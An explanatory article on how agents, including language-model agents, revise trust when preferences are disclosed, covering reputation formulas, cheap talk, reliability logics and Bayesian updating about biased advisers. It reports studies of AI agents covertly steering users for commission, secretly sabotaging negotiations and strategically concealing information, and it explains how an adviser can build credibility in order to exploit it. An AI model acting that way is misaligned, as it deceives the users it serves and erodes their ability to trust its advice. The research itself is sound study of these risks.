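# Disclosure of agent preferences and trust updating in multi-agent systems

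## Preferences, announcements and trust

In a multi-agent system, several agents choose their own actions, and each agent's choices affect the others. The agents may be people, companies, robots or programs built on language models. They often have to rely on one another for information and work, and how much it makes sense to rely on an agent depends partly on what that agent wants. Research on preference disclosure covers how agents revise their trust in one another when they learn what each wants, and what happens when an agent's announcement of its preferences is false.

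Suppose a traveller asks her software agent to book a hotel for under 150 euros a night. Her agent queries a booking site's agent, which recommends the Hotel Aurora. The site earns a commission on every booking, and the Aurora pays a higher rate than nearby hotels. The recommendation may still be good, and the traveller's agent has to decide whether to follow it.

Commercial incentives of this kind can shift what buyers choose, at least in experiments. In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) simulated the travel case with small language models. A simulated traveller judged the same travel bundle twice, once after a message from a model that had been told it was selling for margin and once after a plain factual description. The sales message produced 7.7 extra acceptances per 100 pairs with one model as the traveller and 3.5 with another. Liu chose cases close to the traveller's threshold for accepting,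 where a message could most easily change the decision, so the figures don't estimate the effect on real booking sites.

The evidence from people is stronger. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 readers choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Of the readers who used a search engine that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% picked one. Of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote sponsored titles, 61.2% did. Adding a warning and a visible "Sponsored" label lowered this only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. Telling people about an adviser's interest evidently does not guarantee that they discount its advice.

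### Private, announced and revealed preferences

An agent's *private preference* is the ranking of outcomes that it actually holds, or that the person or company it acts for gave it. The ranking may include utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is. Its *announced preference* is the ranking or utilities it states to others, which may differ from the private ones. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a platform that offers shoppers a buying agent and secretly instructs it to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. A shopper who sends this agent to buy a phonograph for under $500 believes it is working for her, but its private preference is partly the platform's. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes that the buyer's assistant stay neutral and that a merchant that wants to sell run a separate, openly commercial agent.

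Observers can also infer an agent's ranking of options from its choices, which is called a *revealed preference*. On the simplest method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), observers assume that an agent considers X at least as good as Y if it chose X when Y was also available. This inference can be wrong because choices also depend on the agent's beliefs and on the other options available. The booking agent might keep recommending the Aurora because its data wrongly list a swimming pool. The encyclopedia gives the example of a guest who would rather stay for tea than go home, but who leaves when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

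Philosophers disagree about whether machines have preferences at all. Some hold that preferences are states of mind, which machines lack. Others attribute preferences to anything whose behaviour we can best explain by doing so. The answer matters little here, because a ranking that a company wrote into its agent's instructions can steer the agent whether or not the agent has preferences.

*Disclosure* means any step by which others learn an agent's preferences, whether taken by the agent or by whoever runs the system. It matters a good deal whether anyone can check what is disclosed. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, describes *cheap talk* as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. For example, a booking site's chat message "We have no favourites among our hotels" is cheap talk. *Verifiable disclosure* is information that an agent can withhold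 but cannot fake, such as the site's signed commission contract.

Cheap talk can still inform, depending on how far the two sides' interests overlap. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, explains that every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own) where the messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. No other kind of equilibrium exists if the sender wants the same action from the listener whatever the facts are. A booking agent that cares only about selling rooms at the Aurora would recommend the hotel whether it was good or bad, so its recommendation is no evidence of quality. A site that also loses money when guests complain shares some interest with the traveller, so its recommendations can carry information. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the assumption that communication generally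 leads to efficient results and the assumption that nobody should ever believe it.

### Why an agent may be unreliable

*Reliability* here means how far one agent thinks another's statements or judgements should be followed, expressed as a number or a ranking of agents. *Trust* is the willingness to act on those statements, or to delegate a task to the other agent, given its estimated reliability and its interests. An agent can fail the one relying on it because it lacks competence, has different interests, or lies.

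Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, distinguish believing that another agent is able to do something from believing that it is willing to. In their example, an investment game, Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice gives Bob her money, he can turn the 15 dollars into 40, and he then chooses whether to split the proceeds evenly or keep everything. Alice can be sure of Bob's ability and still doubt his willingness to share, because he gets 20 dollars if he shares and 40 if he doesn't.

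An agent may tell the truth even when its interests differ from those of other agents. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) models a player that announces what it will do and then acts. An honest player always does what it announced, while an opportunistic player may act differently. Others can learn to rely on a player's announcements without assuming that it shares their preferences.

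Any of these failings could cause the same bad hotel recommendation. The site's agent may be working from last year's reviews. It may have good data and say only true things, but dwell on the Aurora's merits and leave out the better hotel next door. Or it may falsely claim that the hotel next door is full.

Learning the site's commission rates directly helps the traveller's agent assess only the conflict of interests. The agent still knows nothing about how fresh the reviews are. It now knows the site has a motive to lie, which is a reason for care, but not whether the site has lied. If the disclosure was itself cheap talk, the agent must already have some confidence in the site's honesty for the disclosure to be useful.

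### Trust from past outcomes

The usual computational models of trust do not try to tell these causes apart. They count results. The standard rule comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, who designed it for online marketplaces. After s good outcomes and f bad ones, the estimated probability that the next outcome will be good is

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

If the site's agent has given the traveller eight good recommendations and two bad ones, the estimate is 9/12, or 0.75.

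The added 1 and 2 come from assuming that the agent has a fixed but unknown probability p of giving a good result, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any dealings. This flat distribution is written as Beta(1, 1). As *Trust beyond reputation* (2011) sets out, each good outcome adds one to the first number and each bad outcome adds one to the second, so s good and f bad outcomes give Beta(s + 1, f + 1). The formula is the mean of that distribution. An agent with no record therefore scores 0.5, and one good outcome raises its score to two thirds, whereas a raw percentage would be 100%.

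The single number doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Wang, Hang and Singh (2014), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, point out that one good outcome in two gives the same probability as 100 in 200 but warrants much less confidence. The full distribution shows the difference because it narrows as evidence accumulates. Jøsang and Ismail also allow for partly satisfactory outcomes, which count as part good and part bad, and for a forgetting factor that shrinks old counts so that recent conduct weighs more.

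### Weighing second-hand reports

An agent often has no direct experience of another agent and must rely on reports from others. As a precaution, the beta system weights each report by the reporter's own record. It first converts a record of s good and f bad outcomes into three shares that add up to one: belief, s/(s + f + 2); disbelief, f/(s + f + 2); and uncertainty, 2/(s + f + 2). It then multiplies the report's belief and disbelief by the listener's belief in the reporter and assigns the remainder to uncertainty. Finally, it converts the result back into counts of good and bad outcomes.

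Suppose a reporter passes on a record of eight good and two bad dealings with a seller. Taken at face value, the record gives an estimated probability of 0.75 that a dealing with the seller will be good. If the reporter's earlier reports were right four times and wrong four times, the listener's belief in the reporter is 4/10, and the ten reported dealings count as only 0.8 good and 0.2 bad. The estimate falls to 0.6. If the reporter had been right 18 times out of 18, the estimate would be 0.725. A less reliable reporter leaves the estimate closer to 0.5, the value for a stranger, but the rule never counts bad advice as evidence for its opposite.

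To build a reporter's record, Wang and colleagues have the listener deal with the seller, compare the outcome with the reporter's prediction, and adjust the reporter's score. A confident report changes the score more than a tentative one, so a mistaken warning lowers the reporter's score more if it was based on 100 bad dealings than if it was based on one. TRAVOS, an earlier model, also adjusts advice according to the adviser's past accuracy. *A Dynamic Model for Sharing Reputation of Sellers among Buyers* (2012) criticizes TRAVOS for having to go back over an adviser's past advice every time.

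*Personalized multi-faceted trust modeling to determine trust links in social media* (2021) describes a different measure, which counts how often two agents have agreed about the reputations of others. Agreement is easier to compute but is weaker evidence than accuracy, since two agents who share a mistake will rate each other highly. Other methods start from agreement between whole preference rankings.

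### What a record cannot show

All this counting assumes that each agent behaves according to a fixed type, so that its trustworthiness does not depend on its incentives and it treats everyone alike. Wang and colleagues state this assumption openly, and TRAVOS similarly assumes that sellers act consistently. The assumption is harmless for a thermometer but doubtful for an agent that earns commission.

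Suppose the site's agent made its eight good recommendations and two bad ones while every hotel paid the same commission. The site had nothing to gain by steering travellers towards a particular hotel, so its interests roughly matched theirs. The Aurora then doubles its commission. The trust estimate stays at 0.75, although none of the ten bookings tested how the agent behaves when the site can earn more by steering. If the agent starts to steer, it takes seven bad bookings in a row to bring the estimate below one half, or five with a forgetting factor of 0.9 applied at each booking. Disclosure of the new rate would alert the traveller's agent before the first bad booking. How far it should then lower its trust is a problem in Bayesian updating about the adviser's interests.

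An agent can also build a good record in order to exploit it later. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for 135,805 dollars, but the buyer became suspicious just in time. Two of the men had good ratings, earned partly by rating each other favourably and partly through honest sales beforehand. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) had already analysed the general case, in which one agent must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. An opportunist may look exactly like a friend, building credibility through accurate information and useful service, until a situation arises in which it gains more by exploiting that credibility.

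Records can also make an honest agent look hostile. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five language-model agents negotiate a series of deals while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. Since aims were private, the honest parties could not tell directly whether a rejection was sabotage or hard bargaining. Under the beta rule, honest agents in the main experiment trusted the saboteur least in roughly nine assessments out of ten with the two models that the researchers studied most closely. A fixed rubric based largely on voting behaviour did worse with one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When its agents voted on a proposal from a party they distrusted, that party was usually an honest hard bargainer and was the saboteur less than a third of the time. An honest party could have explained its rejections by disclosing the lowest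 offer it would accept, but the saboteur could have announced a similar figure.

### Preferences and judgements

A preference is neither right nor wrong, so a traveller who would rather have a quiet room than a sea view is not mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise distinguishes preferences, which concern value, from matters of fact. A judgement, such as the claim that the Aurora hotel is ten minutes' walk from the station, is right or wrong, and anyone with a map can check this one. "The Aurora will suit you best" is also a judgement, but an unusual one, because whether it is right depends on the traveller's own preferences.

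A record of good and bad outcomes measures different things for judgements and preferences. Judgements can be assessed against the facts, but how good a hotel is depends much more on the customer's taste. Two honest guests can therefore rate the same room in opposite ways, and an accurate reporter may still be a poor guide for someone with different tastes. An announced preference is false only if it differs from the private one, which outsiders usually cannot check.

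An agent that revises a judgement after hearing the others may have learned something, since they may have had better evidence. Hearing what the others want gives it no comparable reason to want the same, unless it also learns something new about the outcomes. Much of the recent evidence on groups of language models comes from judgement tasks, where experimenters can score the answers and detect when a model gives up a correct one because its peers disagree. These tasks don't show whether models give up preferences as readily, which is harder to test.

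## Updating reliability by comparing announced preferences

An announced preference can change what a listener wants, or how much the listener relies on the agent that announced it. Logicians had already modelled how reliance on others changes what an agent wants. Ghosh and Sano, in *Valuing Others' Opinions* (2017), also modelled how hearing what others want changes an agent's reliance on them. They mention people who unfriend each other over their preferences, and cite the philosopher Helen De Cruz's remarks on being friends with a Brexiter. Jirakunkanok, Sano and Tojo had earlier examined changes of reliability in legal cases, in *Analyzing Reliability Change in Legal Case* (2015), but Ghosh and Sano claim their logic is new because preferences cause the change.

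### Two rankings for each agent

Each agent in the logic has a preference order over a finite set of outcomes. The notation u ≤ᵢ v means that agent i finds outcome v at least as good as outcome u. Each agent also has a reliability order over all the agents, itself included, and j ≼ᵢ k means that i considers k at least as reliable as j. Agent i can compare any two agents and may consider them equally reliable.

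This notion of reliability is much less informative than the score between 0 and 1 that the beta rule computes from past outcomes. It is only comparative, so an agent may rank Ken above John while considering both unreliable. It also ignores subject matter, so whoever ranks highest on pictures also ranks highest on plumbing.

In Ghosh and Sano's running example, three flatmates are deciding whether to hang a Monet print on the left or the right wall of their living room. Isabella and Ken prefer the right wall and John prefers the left. Isabella trusts John's taste most and ranks her own and Ken's equally. John trusts Isabella's taste most and ranks his own and Ken's equally. Ken trusts his own taste most and ranks the other two equally.

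The flatmates announce their preferences honestly. Ghosh and Sano model the effect of an announcement but not the act of making it, so announced and private preferences are the same in their logic.

### Changing one's own preferences

Let X be the set of agents that i considers most reliable. Ghosh and Sano define two rules for revising i's preferences. Under both, i ranks outcome v above outcome u whenever every agent in X does. The rules differ in how i orders the outcomes that the agents in X don't unanimously rank above or below any other. Under the *conservative upgrade*, i treats them all as equally good, while under the *radical upgrade*, i keeps its old order among them.

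Suppose Isabella relied equally on John and Ken, who disagree about the walls, and relied on both more than on herself. The conservative rule would leave her indifferent, and the radical rule would leave her preferring the right wall as before.

In the actual example, each flatmate considers one person most reliable, and that person has a clear preference, so both rules amount to copying that person. Isabella copies John and now wants the left wall, while John copies Isabella and now wants the right wall. Ken copies himself. Isabella and John have swapped positions, so the flat is as divided as before. If they announce their new preferences and revise again, they swap back, and they can keep swapping forever.

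The swap depends on Isabella and John revising at the same time. If John goes first, he adopts Isabella's preference for the right wall. Isabella then looks to John, who now wants the right wall, and keeps her preference, so all three agree. If Isabella goes first, she and John both end up wanting the left wall, and only Ken wants the right. Ghosh and Sano write their formulas one agent at a time to keep the notation simple, but say they intend the revisions to be simultaneous.

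People often learn what others want without learning why. In *Reliability-Based Preference Dynamics*, Velázquez-Quesada (2017) accepts that revising one's preferences on that basis is not completely rational, but considers it realistic. He also offers sceptics another reading, in which the revised ranking is only what an agent decides to announce to keep the discussion going, and the reliability order ranks people by how much the agent wants to please them. The mathematics is the same on either reading, so a logic of this kind cannot show whether an agent has changed its mind or is being agreeable.

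### Changing whom one relies on

The rules for reliability compare agents' preference orders. Two agents *fully match* if their orders are identical over all outcomes. They have *zero match* if they rank every pair of outcomes differently.

Under the *full-match rule*, agent i forms a group V containing itself and every agent that fully matches it. Under the *zero-match rule*, V contains the agents that have zero match with i, and i itself is left out. In either case i moves everyone in V above everyone outside V and keeps its old order within each part. Formally, k is at least as reliable as j in the new order if

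- k is in V and j is not, or
- j and k are both in V or both outside it, and j ≼ᵢ k held before.

Ghosh and Sano have Isabella use the full-match rule and John the zero-match rule. Ken changes nothing.

Only Ken shares Isabella's preference, so her V is {Isabella, Ken}. She ranked herself and Ken equally before, and they remain tied, but both now rank above John. Ghosh and Sano give a different result, with Isabella lowest, John in the middle and Ken at the top. Their definition can't produce that order, because it cannot place John above Isabella in her own ranking. The error doesn't affect the outcome, because in both orders whoever Isabella ranks highest wants the right wall.

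Isabella and Ken both disagree with John about the only pair of options, so his V is {Isabella, Ken}. Isabella stays above Ken, and John drops to the bottom. Ghosh and Sano say that John's order does not change. Strictly, Ken has moved from level with John to above him, but John still ranks Isabella as most reliable, and the next step depends only on that.

The flatmates now apply the conservative upgrade. Isabella follows herself and Ken, John follows Isabella, and Ken follows himself.

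| Flatmate | Wants at first | Relies on most at first | Wants after revising preferences only | Relies on most after the reliability update | Wants after both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella | right | John | left | herself and Ken | right |
| John | left | Isabella | right | Isabella | right |
| Ken | right | himself | right | himself | right |

Isabella ends up wanting what she wanted at the start. The reliability update has only stopped her from deferring to John, who still defers to her. Agreement depends on this asymmetry. If John also used the full-match rule, he would rank himself first and keep wanting the left wall, whatever Isabella did. If both used the zero-match rule, they would keep swapping preferences. Of the four ways to assign them one rule each, only the one in the example leads them to agree.

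### When copying leads to unanimity

Before logicians added reliability updates, they worked out when a group with fixed reliability orders comes to agree. In *Agreeing to Agree*, Ghosh and Velázquez-Quesada (2015) consider agents who each consider exactly one agent most reliable. In every round, all agents simultaneously adopt the whole preference ranking of the agent they rely on most. An agent's ranking after several rounds is the original ranking of the agent found by starting with the first agent and moving, once per round, to whichever agent the current one relies on most. If all the original rankings differ, the group becomes unanimous if and only if all these chains reach the same agent after the same number of steps.

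The agent where the chains meet must therefore rely most on itself. Otherwise all the chains would continue together to the next agent, whose own chain could never have met the others. So the test is whether every chain ends at the same self-reliant agent.

In one example, three colleagues must choose among three restaurants for an office party. From best to worst, Alan ranks them 3, 2, 1, Barbara 1, 2, 3, and Chiara 3, 1, 2. Barbara relies most on Alan, Alan on Chiara, and Chiara on herself. In the first round, Alan copies Chiara's ranking and Barbara copies Alan's old one, 3, 2, 1. In the second round, Barbara copies Alan again and gets Chiara's ranking, so all three agree. If Alan had relied most on Barbara instead, the two of them would have swapped rankings in every round, like Isabella and John.

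Chiara's original ranking has replaced the other two, and it would have done the same in a group of fifty if all the chains led to her. Whether she was right about the restaurants made no difference. The condition identifies whose ranking will prevail, but whether that is good depends on how well the agents chose whom to rely on.

Rankings with ties complicate matters only at the beginning. An agent may break ties in its most reliable colleague's ranking by using the second most reliable colleague's ranking, then the third's, and so on. Ghosh and Velázquez-Quesada prove that after finitely many rounds no more ties can break and the agents behave as simple copiers. A unanimous group also stays unanimous under these rules. But in *We discuss, then we decide*, Ghosh and Velázquez-Quesada (2015) describe other plausible rules, which sort outcomes into layers and move some layers above others.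 Under these, a group that already agrees may change its ranking again.

Two agents who rely on each other deadlock because each copies the other's preference outright. Velázquez-Quesada describes his approach as a qualitative version of DeGroot's model, in which each agent takes a weighted average of everyone's probabilities. The same averaging can be applied to strength of preference. Let 1 stand for a firm preference for the right wall and 0 for the left, and suppose Isabella and John each give the other's view a weight of 0.6 and their own 0.4. They start at 1 and 0, move to 0.4 and 0.6, then to 0.52 and 0.48, and approach 0.5, where they agree but neither prefers one wall to the other.

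Researchers are still working on the general problem. AIhub's *How can we characterize consensus in a network of agents* (2026) describes research on agents that revise their beliefs one exchange at a time, such as transport agents with conflicting information about a train strike. The researchers are studying whether a group must end up agreeing, and on what, if influence can eventually travel from every agent to every other. Agents that copy each other simultaneously need not agree, since Isabella and John influence each other and never reach agreement.

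### Scoring shared and conflicting values

The match rules compare rankings of outcomes. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*, instead compare what agents care about, such as safety or comfort. They start from the weakness of records: past conduct is little help in a new situation or with a stranger. Their full formula for trust is a weighted sum of a part based on past observations and a part based on knowledge of the other agent, but they develop only the second part. For a given task, agent A's trust in agent B is

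(number of values they share) − (number of A's values that conflict with one of B's).

Two agents can give each other different trust scores on this measure, because each takes the number of values they share and subtracts the number of its own values that conflict with the other's. Suppose a traveller's agent cares about low prices, quiet, privacy and a sea view, and a booking site's agent cares about low prices, quiet, collecting guest data, targeted advertising and quick check-in. They share two values, and the traveller's concern for privacy conflicts with the site's interest in data and in advertising. The traveller's agent counts one conflict and scores the site at 2 − 1 = 1. The site's agent counts two and scores the traveller at 2 − 2 = 0.

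Chhogyal and colleagues also consider delegation. Suppose the site's agent needs a payment company to complete the booking, and the company values low prices, collecting guest data and thorough identity checks, which conflict with quick check-in. If the site's agent considers only its own values, it finds two shared values and one conflict, for a score of 2 − 1 = 1. If it is *cautious* on the traveller's behalf, it counts only values that all three share, but counts conflicts with either the traveller's values or its own, which gives 1 − 2 = −1. If it is *bold*, it counts the same conflicts, but also counts any value the company shares with either the traveller or the site's agent, which gives 2 − 2 = 0. In one of their examples, a cautious agent and a bold one with the same values choose differently between the same two candidates.

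The score gives every value equal weight. Chhogyal and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing how agents rank their values with Kendall's tau distance, which counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. The same measure would improve the match rules. Five outcomes can be ranked without ties in 120 ways. Compared with a given agent's ranking, one of these is a full match, the exact reverse is a zero match, and the other 118 are neither. Under the full-match rule, an agent who disagrees about one of the ten pairs gets no more credit than one who disagrees about all ten. Ghosh and Sano say that more general definitions are possible, but that they use simple ones to convey the idea.

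A more basic difficulty is that both approaches need true information about what the other agents want. Chhogyal and colleagues call it "quite a strong assumption" that values are publicly visible, and propose that an agent use its beliefs about another's values instead. Often the only source for those beliefs is what the other agent announces.

### Is similarity a good reason to rely on someone?

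Some evidence suggests that language models treat similar values as a reason for trust. In *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*, Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025) gave pairs of language-model agents particular values, had them talk, and asked them to rate each other. Pairs with more similar values reported more trust and closeness. Because these results are ratings rather than tests of performance, they don't show whether the trust was deserved.

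In matters of taste, an agent can often judge how reliable another is by comparing their announced preferences. If two travellers have ranked the same ten hotels in the same order, and one of them has stayed at an eleventh, her opinion of it is a good guide to what the other would think. Similar preferences also give some protection against conflicts of interest, because agents that want the same things have less reason to mislead each other. But their preferences can stop matching when incentives change, as when one hotel raises the commission it pays a booking site.

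Similarity is much weaker evidence of competence. Chhogyal and colleagues suggest that a client who values beauty can trust an architect who also values beauty to deliver a beautiful design. The shared value gives the client reason to expect the architect to try, but many people who love beautiful buildings couldn't design one. Likewise, Ken's preference for the right wall is no evidence that he can hang a picture straight, yet a single reliability order that doesn't distinguish topics would move him up for both purposes.

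When agents compare judgements instead of preferences, agreement can be evidence of competence, but the strength of that evidence depends on the listener's own accuracy. Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. It meets a stranger who is equally likely to be a good judge, right 90% of the time, or someone who guesses. If their errors are independent, the agent will agree with a good judge 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) and with a guesser 50% of the time. One agreement therefore raises the probability that the stranger is a good judge from 50% to about 57%. If the agent were only guessing, agreement would leave that probability at 50%, and if the agent were right just 40% of the time, agreement would lower it to about 46%.

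This gives the zero-match rule a weak rationale. Ghosh and Sano say only that an agent may "for some reason" rely more on those who differ from it. Relying on people because they disagree with you makes sense if you think your own judgement is worse than chance, and John has a low opinion of his taste. Few agents will think that of themselves, and one that knew it was usually wrong about yes-or-no questions could reverse its own answers instead.

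More seriously, the full-match rule can prevent an agent from ever revising its preferences. After an agent applies the rule, its most reliable agents all have the same ranking as it does. If that ranking has no ties, neither the conservative nor the radical upgrade can change it, however many others disagree and however good their reasons. If everyone in a group applies the rule before revising, the group ends up unanimous only if it was unanimous to begin with. The rule produced agreement among the flatmates because John wasn't using it.

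A less extreme rule could weigh both similarity and past accuracy, as the weighted sum in Chhogyal and colleagues' formula would allow. An agent could also keep a separate reliability order for each topic. Either change would let an agent trust another that has different tastes but knows more.

### What the proofs establish

Most of Ghosh and Sano's paper is about the formal language in which they state these rules, a *two-dimensional hybrid logic*. "Two-dimensional" means that a formula is true or false of a pair consisting of an outcome and an agent. "Hybrid" means that the language has names for individual outcomes and agents. It can express, for example, that among the people who want the right wall, Ken is one of those Isabella considers most reliable.

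They prove that their system of axioms and rules is *sound* (everything derivable in it is true in every model of the kind described above) and *complete* (everything true in all such models is derivable). They then extend both results to the updates by translating each statement about the situation after an update into an equivalent statement about the situation before it. For example, "After her conservative upgrade, Isabella prefers the left wall" becomes the claim that everyone she now considers most reliable prefers the left wall.

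Ghosh and Sano also show that the logic is *decidable* if the numbers of outcomes and agents are fixed, meaning that a mechanical procedure can determine whether any given formula always holds. With two outcomes and three agents, each agent has 4 possible preference orders and 13 possible reliability orders, which gives 52³, or 140,608, possible situations, and a computer could check them all. With five outcomes and five agents there are about 7 × 10³², so decidability doesn't guarantee that the procedure is fast. In 2017, they did not know whether the basic logic is decidable without fixed numbers.

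Such proofs guarantee that one can reason correctly about what the update rules do, but they do not show whether real agents follow the rules or whether they should.

### Manipulation

Ghosh and Velázquez-Quesada noted in 2015 that strategic behaviour becomes an issue once agents have beliefs about one another's preferences. Ghosh and Sano's 2017 paper likewise ends with manipulation as an open question. The abstract of the journal version, *Rely more or less, for better or for worse* (Ghosh and Sano, 2022), lists the same subjects, namely changes of reliability and preference, axioms and decidability, but does not mention manipulation.

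Anyone who knows that Isabella uses the full-match rule can rise in her reliability order by announcing her own ranking back to her. An impostor that does this gains little on the current question, since Isabella would only be following her own preference. But the reliability order isn't specific to a topic, so it carries over to the next question, where the impostor can announce a different ranking. The impostor will then lose its place if Isabella compares rankings again before deciding whom to follow, but it may get its way if she doesn't.

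Other logicians have developed parts of the theory this would need. *Strategic Voting and the Logic of Knowledge* (2013) covers voters who are uncertain of each other's preferences. When one voter truthfully reveals her ranking, another may learn that he can get a better result by voting against his own ranking. Voters take these announcements to be true, so the risk is to the honest speaker rather than the listener. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) gives formal rules for truthful, lying and bluffing announcements. It also covers listeners who cannot rule out a lie but find some kinds of announcement more plausible than others. Its announcements, such as a false claim to know another player's number in a riddle, concern facts and what agents know rather than which agents to rely on.

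A group can also be steered without anyone misreporting a preference. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, a group takes up issues one at a time, and members with no opinion on an issue follow the majority. In the worst case, this process destroys a consensus that already existed, although the damage was often mild in simulations. The chair can sometimes determine whether the group reaches a consensus, or which one it reaches, by choosing the order of the issues.

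## Updating trust in an adviser whose interests are disclosed

The match rules raise an agent's standing when its preferences resemble the listener's. An adviser's interests also matter more directly, because they affect what it would have recommended if the facts had been different. A booking site that earns double commission on the Aurora may recommend it even if the rooms are bad. A listener that knows an adviser's interests can use Bayes' rule to work out how much its recommendation should change the listener's beliefs.

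### Reweighing a recommendation

Suppose a shopper consults an adviser about products, half of which are good and half bad. With probability 0.7 the adviser is *aligned*, meaning it wants what the shopper wants, and its recommendations are right 90% of the time. Otherwise it is *biased* and always says "buy". This is the last round of a model from Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), with numbers filled in.

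If a product is good, the chance that the adviser says "buy" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3, or 0.93. If the product is bad, the chance is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3, or 0.37. After hearing "buy", the shopper should therefore put the probability that the product is good at 0.93 / (0.93 + 0.37), or about 0.72.

If the shopper learns that the adviser is aligned, her probability that the product is good rises to 0.90. If she learns that it is biased, the probability returns to 0.50, where it was before she asked, because a biased adviser's "buy" is not evidence for or against the product. She should go below 0.50 only if she has another reason for suspicion, such as knowing that bad products pay higher commissions.

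Disclosure helps the shopper only if it changes what she does. If she buys whenever the chance of a good product is above 0.4, she will follow a "buy" recommendation whether she learns that the adviser is aligned, learns that the adviser is biased, or learns neither. If her threshold is 0.6, she will follow it unless she learns that the adviser is biased. If her threshold is 0.8, she will follow it only if she learns that the adviser is aligned, so without disclosure she ignores even an aligned adviser's advice to buy.

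Hearing "buy" lowers the shopper's probability that the adviser is aligned, because a biased adviser always says it and an aligned one says it half the time. Averaging 0.90 and 0.50 with the original weights of 0.7 and 0.3 therefore gives a figure that is too high, 0.78. The probability of alignment changes again when she finds out how good the product was.

| Adviser's recommendation | Product turns out to be | Probability that the adviser is aligned |
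|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | 0.70 |
| "buy" | not yet known | 0.54 |
| "buy" | good | 0.68 |
| "buy" | bad | 0.19 |
| "do not buy" | good or bad | 1.00 |

Even a good purchase slightly lowers the probability that the adviser is aligned, since a biased adviser recommends every good product and an aligned one fails to recommend a tenth of them. Three good recommendations in a row lower this probability to 0.63, while raising the beta rule's estimate from 0.5 to 0.8. The beta rule's estimate rises because it counts good outcomes, but the shopper has no reason to think the adviser would advise against a product if it has never done so.

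### When the listener knows the size of the bias

Many advisers with a stake in the decision also care somewhat about accuracy, such as a booking site that loses money when guests complain. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such an adviser can communicate by cheap talk.

In the standard example, the adviser knows a hotel's quality, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The listener wants to estimate it as accurately as possible. The adviser wants the estimate to exceed the truth by a fixed amount b, which both sides know. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the listener's estimate and the estimate that side wants.

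The adviser cannot report the exact quality in equilibrium. If b is 0.05 and the listener believes every number, the adviser gains by adding 0.05. If the listener subtracts 0.05 to compensate, the adviser gains by adding 0.10, and so on. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium the adviser reveals only which of several intervals the quality lies in. The listener then uses the middle of that interval as its estimate.

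For this to work, an adviser whose hotel lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages. The estimate it would like, b above the boundary, must therefore be halfway between the two intervals' midpoints, which requires each interval to be 4b longer than the one below it. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the resulting length of the lowest of N intervals:

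(1 − 2N(N − 1)b) / N.

This length must be positive, so N distinct messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With b = 0.05, at most three messages are possible, because 2N(N − 1)b is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four. The adviser can say "poor" for qualities up to 0.13, "fair" up to 0.47 and "good" above that, and the listener's estimates are 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. An adviser with a hotel of quality 0.40 would like an estimate of 0.45, so it says "fair", because 0.30 is closer to 0.45 than 0.73 is. The listener's average squared error is about four fifths lower than if it ignored the advice. If b is 0.25 or more, two distinct messages are impossible and the advice conveys nothing.

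The adviser in this model is believable because it is vague, but language models don't seem to behave this way by default. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the adviser's role and told each one the true value, its own bias and how both sides would be scored. The models mostly reported the true value plus their bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the true value, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating.

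Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. But when the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other models almost never did. The reasoning models could evidently conceal more than they usually did. Each task was also a single exchange, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would do against a listener that kept correcting for their bias.

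### Building credibility in order to spend it

In the shopping example, "do not buy" proves alignment only because biased advisers never say it. But a biased adviser that expects to be consulted again may say it to build the kind of credibility Sobel described and exploit it later.

Suppose a biased adviser has evidence that a product is bad, and such evidence is right 90% of the time. If the adviser says "buy", the shopper puts the chance that the product is good at 0.72. If it says "do not buy", she puts the chance at 0.10, so an honest warning hurts this sale. But the warning also convinces her that the adviser is aligned, so the next time it says "buy", she will put the chance at 0.90. If it had said "buy" this time, that later figure would have been 0.56 on average. If the adviser's profit is proportional to her confidence, as Morris assumes, the warning is more profitable overall when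 the next sale is worth more than about 1.8 times as much as this one.

A shopper who understands this should give less weight to a warning. If half of biased advisers report honestly in the first round, a "do not buy" report raises the probability that the adviser is aligned from 0.70 to 0.82.

While the adviser is building its reputation, it gives accurate information, so the listener benefits too. Sobel uses this to explain why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. These arrangements become risky when one decision is worth much more than those likely to follow, because the adviser may then gain more by lying than by keeping the listener's trust.

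### Honest advisers who avoid looking biased

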